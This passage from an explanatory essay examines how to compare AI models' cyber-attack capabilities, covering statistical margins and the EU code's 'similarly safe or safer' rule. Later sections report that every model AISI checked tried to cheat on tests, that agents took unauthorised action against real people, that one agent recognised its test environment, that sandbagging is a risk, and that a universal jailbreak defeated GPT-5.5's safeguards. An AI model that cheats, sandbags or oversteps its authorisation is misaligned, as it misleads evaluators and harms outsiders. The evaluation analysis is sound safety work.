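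*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows why the comparison and the absolute result both matter. In this joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 also never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

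Kimi K3 was clearly behind other models. But AISI and CAISI also concluded from its single success that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, once someone had given it access and told it to do so. That ability matters to the people defending such networks even if the model ranks below others.

### The wider evidence

Epoch AI tried to settle how Mythos and GPT-5.5 compare by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

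Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some testers had used the earlier Mythos checkpoint, and many of the first benchmarks were so easy for both models that they could show little difference. Later, harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed a difference.

The index also has weaknesses. Some of its benchmarks give a model one attempt at each task, while others count the best of 8, 12 or 16. Epoch AI had to estimate how many tasks in some benchmarks were possible. It also couldn't include Mythos's success on Cooling Tower, because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. Still, the review is much better evidence than 6 successes against 3, and it supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the April version was stronger at exploiting known flaws.

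The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, after some companies had started using Mythos to search their software. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to that work. The increase could have come from a better model, much more searching, or both. To separate these effects, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

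One small case suggests that the older tools were already good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity.

### Choosing a margin before the test

The similar scores in AISI's test don't show that Anthropic could have skipped its cautious release. The Decoder suggested they did, since GPT-5.5 was already available to the public. But the test was too small to rule out a large difference between the models, and the public release of one dangerous model doesn't show that releasing a second would be harmless.

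"No significant difference" means only that the test didn't detect one, so a company that wants to find no difference can run a small test.

A better method adapts Fishtest's non-regression test, which accepts a change only if the results are good evidence against a loss larger than a set amount. Medical researchers call a similar design a non-inferiority trial. For a dangerous capability, the concern is that the new model might be too much better than an older one that people have already judged safe:

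1. Before the test, choose the older model and the largest increase in score that would be tolerable.
2. Run both models on the same kind of tasks and calculate the new model's lead.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the lead, which gives an upper limit with 5% error.
4. Conclude that the increase is tolerable only if the upper limit is below the margin.

Suppose both models really solve 70% of tasks, and the tester chooses a margin of 10 points. For an 80% chance of passing, with different tasks for each model, the number of tasks each one needs is

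*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.10² ≈ 260

A margin of 5 points would take about 1,040 tasks per model, and a margin of 2 points about 6,500. Using the same tasks for both models would roughly halve these numbers if the models disagree as often as Wang found on many benchmarks.

The next table applies both methods to three invented results, with a margin of 10 points.

| Tasks per model | Scores, new and old | Ordinary test | Upper limit of the lead | Is the increase tolerable? |
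|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% and 70% | No significant difference | 20 points | Not shown |
| 260 | 71% and 70% | No significant difference | 8 points | Yes |
| 2,000 | 74% and 70% | New model is better | 6 points | Yes |

With the ordinary test, the company would do best to run only 30 tasks. With a margin, a small test counts against the company, because uncertainty raises the upper limit. The third model is certainly more capable than the old one, but by less than the amount chosen beforehand.

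By this standard, AISI had far too few expert exercises to show that either model was no more dangerous than the other. With about 30 independent results per model, a comparison would have an 80% chance of passing only if the margin were as wide as 29 points. AISI hadn't designed the exercises for this purpose, and writing 260 expert exercises would take a lot of skilled work.

The hardest step is choosing the margin, since nobody can convert 10 points on a benchmark into an amount of harm. The average can also hide an important change, because a new model might fail some tasks that the old one solved but complete one that no earlier model could, leaving the average the same. This is plausible, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Testers should therefore also check whether any task that only the new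 model solves would make a new kind of attack possible.

Every new model has to be compared with the same older model. Suppose five new models are each 9 points better than the one before. If each is compared only with its predecessor, all five could pass a test that allows gains of up to 10 points, and the last would be 45 points above the original model.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

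The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes a rule that depends on this kind of comparison, allowing lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act.

The company first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

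The new model then has to meet three criteria for the risk in question, such as cyberattacks:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
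- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and the company has no other reason to expect such an increase.

The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped.

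These criteria are stricter than a rule that accepts any difference too small to be significant. But the chapter gives no number for the negligible margin, and some tolerance is unavoidable. Suppose a company tested an exact copy of the reference model on ten independent benchmarks. Each score would have about an even chance of being higher than the reference model's by luck, so the chance that none would be higher is about 1 in 1,000.

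A company could read the margin of error as permission to accept any increase that wasn't statistically significant. Small, noisy benchmarks would then make it easier to qualify. The requirement for a wide safety margin supports the opposite reading, in which uncertainty counts against the new model. Regulators could remove the ambiguity by asking companies to state a margin in advance and show that the upper limit of the estimated increase is below it.

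The exact wording matters because the status removes some checks that could reveal a mistake. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that a similarly safe model can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report either.

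The exemptions make sense because skilled evaluators are scarce, and repeating a full assessment for every small update would waste their time. The company must still explain to the EU's AI Office how the model meets the criteria. A model released since the chapter came out can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. This limits gradual drift, as long as a model that used the exemptions doesn't count as having completed it.

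A company usually can't use a rival's closed model as the reference in place of one of its own. The chapter assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but about other models only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. OpenAI therefore couldn't normally use Mythos as the reference for GPT-5.5, however similar their scores were. A company could more easily use a rival's open model. METR's (2025) template for companies' safety frameworks includes a section on similarly safe or safer models, so companies may well write the rule into their own policies.

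Another part of the chapter does refer to other companies' models, exempting a company from the measures against theft and unauthorised access if its model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

But "less capable" is hard to apply when models have different strengths. On AISI's short exercises, the downloadable GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16. Another model could be weaker than GLM-5.2 on one test and stronger on the other, and neither test covers biology. The rule for similarly safe models avoids part of this problem because it applies to each risk separately, and the theft exemption would be clearer if it did the same.

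According to the chapter, such comparisons refer to a single version of each model. This is necessary because a comparison that names only "Mythos Preview" could give a different result depending on which of the two Mythos checkpoints the company tested.

### Refusals

Unlike chess engines, AI models refuse harmful requests, and companies add separate filters to block such requests. These safeguards can lower a model's score without removing the underlying capability.

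An attacker might get around a model's safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeated its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

Testers therefore try to use model versions that don't refuse. AISI can have developers' cyber filters switched off because it is a trusted testing partner. In the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. With safeguards on, the American models' scores would have reflected the safeguards as well as the models' skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused AISI's exercises, but a few more attempts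 were usually enough to get an answer.

Testing a closed model without its safeguards can overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it. That is a good reason to test the safeguards separately. The EU's chapter asks companies to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. For open models, the result without safeguards is closer to what an attacker would get, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and the developer can't monitor or ban its users.

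### Models that recognise a test or cheat

A model might also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested. Testing two models under identical conditions doesn't correct for this, because one might sandbag while the other doesn't.

AI models can recognise a test in practice. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent running inside its closed test environment had identified the institute by name, despite AISI's countermeasures. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of the test, although this case doesn't show that the agent deliberately lowered its performance.

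The EU's chapter requires companies to minimise the risk of sandbagging. It suggests rerunning tests under varied conditions, reading records of what the model did, and training the model further to bring out its abilities. AISI has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. None of these methods can prove that a low score reflects the model's full ability, so a low score deserves more suspicion than a high one.

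High scores can be wrong too. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, for example by taking actions outside the rules of the task. A chess referee program rejects illegal moves, but a model that cheats on a capability test can appear to have a capability when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempted cheating in 11.4% of runs for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, a difference larger than the 2.8-point gap between their expert scores. These rates don't show that cheating produced GPT-5.5's lead, but a close comparison is hard to trust unless the testers have checked the successful runs.

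Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm, so testers may have to choose between realism and safety, which chess engine testers never have to do. AISI had allowed models to use the internet, as a human attacker could, and had switched off their cyber filters. During 122 runs with seven models, some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since made its test environment more secure, but a more restricted environment may be easier for a model to recognise as a test and may prevent it from showing what it could do outside.

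### Results that testers can't publish

CCRL can let anyone download its games because strong chess moves aren't dangerous. A complete record of a successful cyberattack could teach someone to repeat it. It could also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. AISI therefore publishes scores, budgets and the general design of its simulations but keeps many details private.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. They can't repeat AISI's private tests exactly or recalculate its scores from the original attempts, as they could with CCRL's ratings. A company might also use secrecy to hide weak evidence.

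The usual response is to let a few trusted outsiders see the private material. Two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's work. Under the EU's chapter, companies must send the AI Office all the results needed to understand a model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Independent evaluators who are given access after release can publish their findings if they follow the company's disclosure rules. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, but it can if publishing would materially increase the risk.

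Confidential checking still requires the public to trust the checkers, but many useful numbers don't have to be secret. AISI could publish how many of the expert exercises only GPT-5.5 solved, how many only Mythos solved, and how often each model succeeded on repeated attempts.
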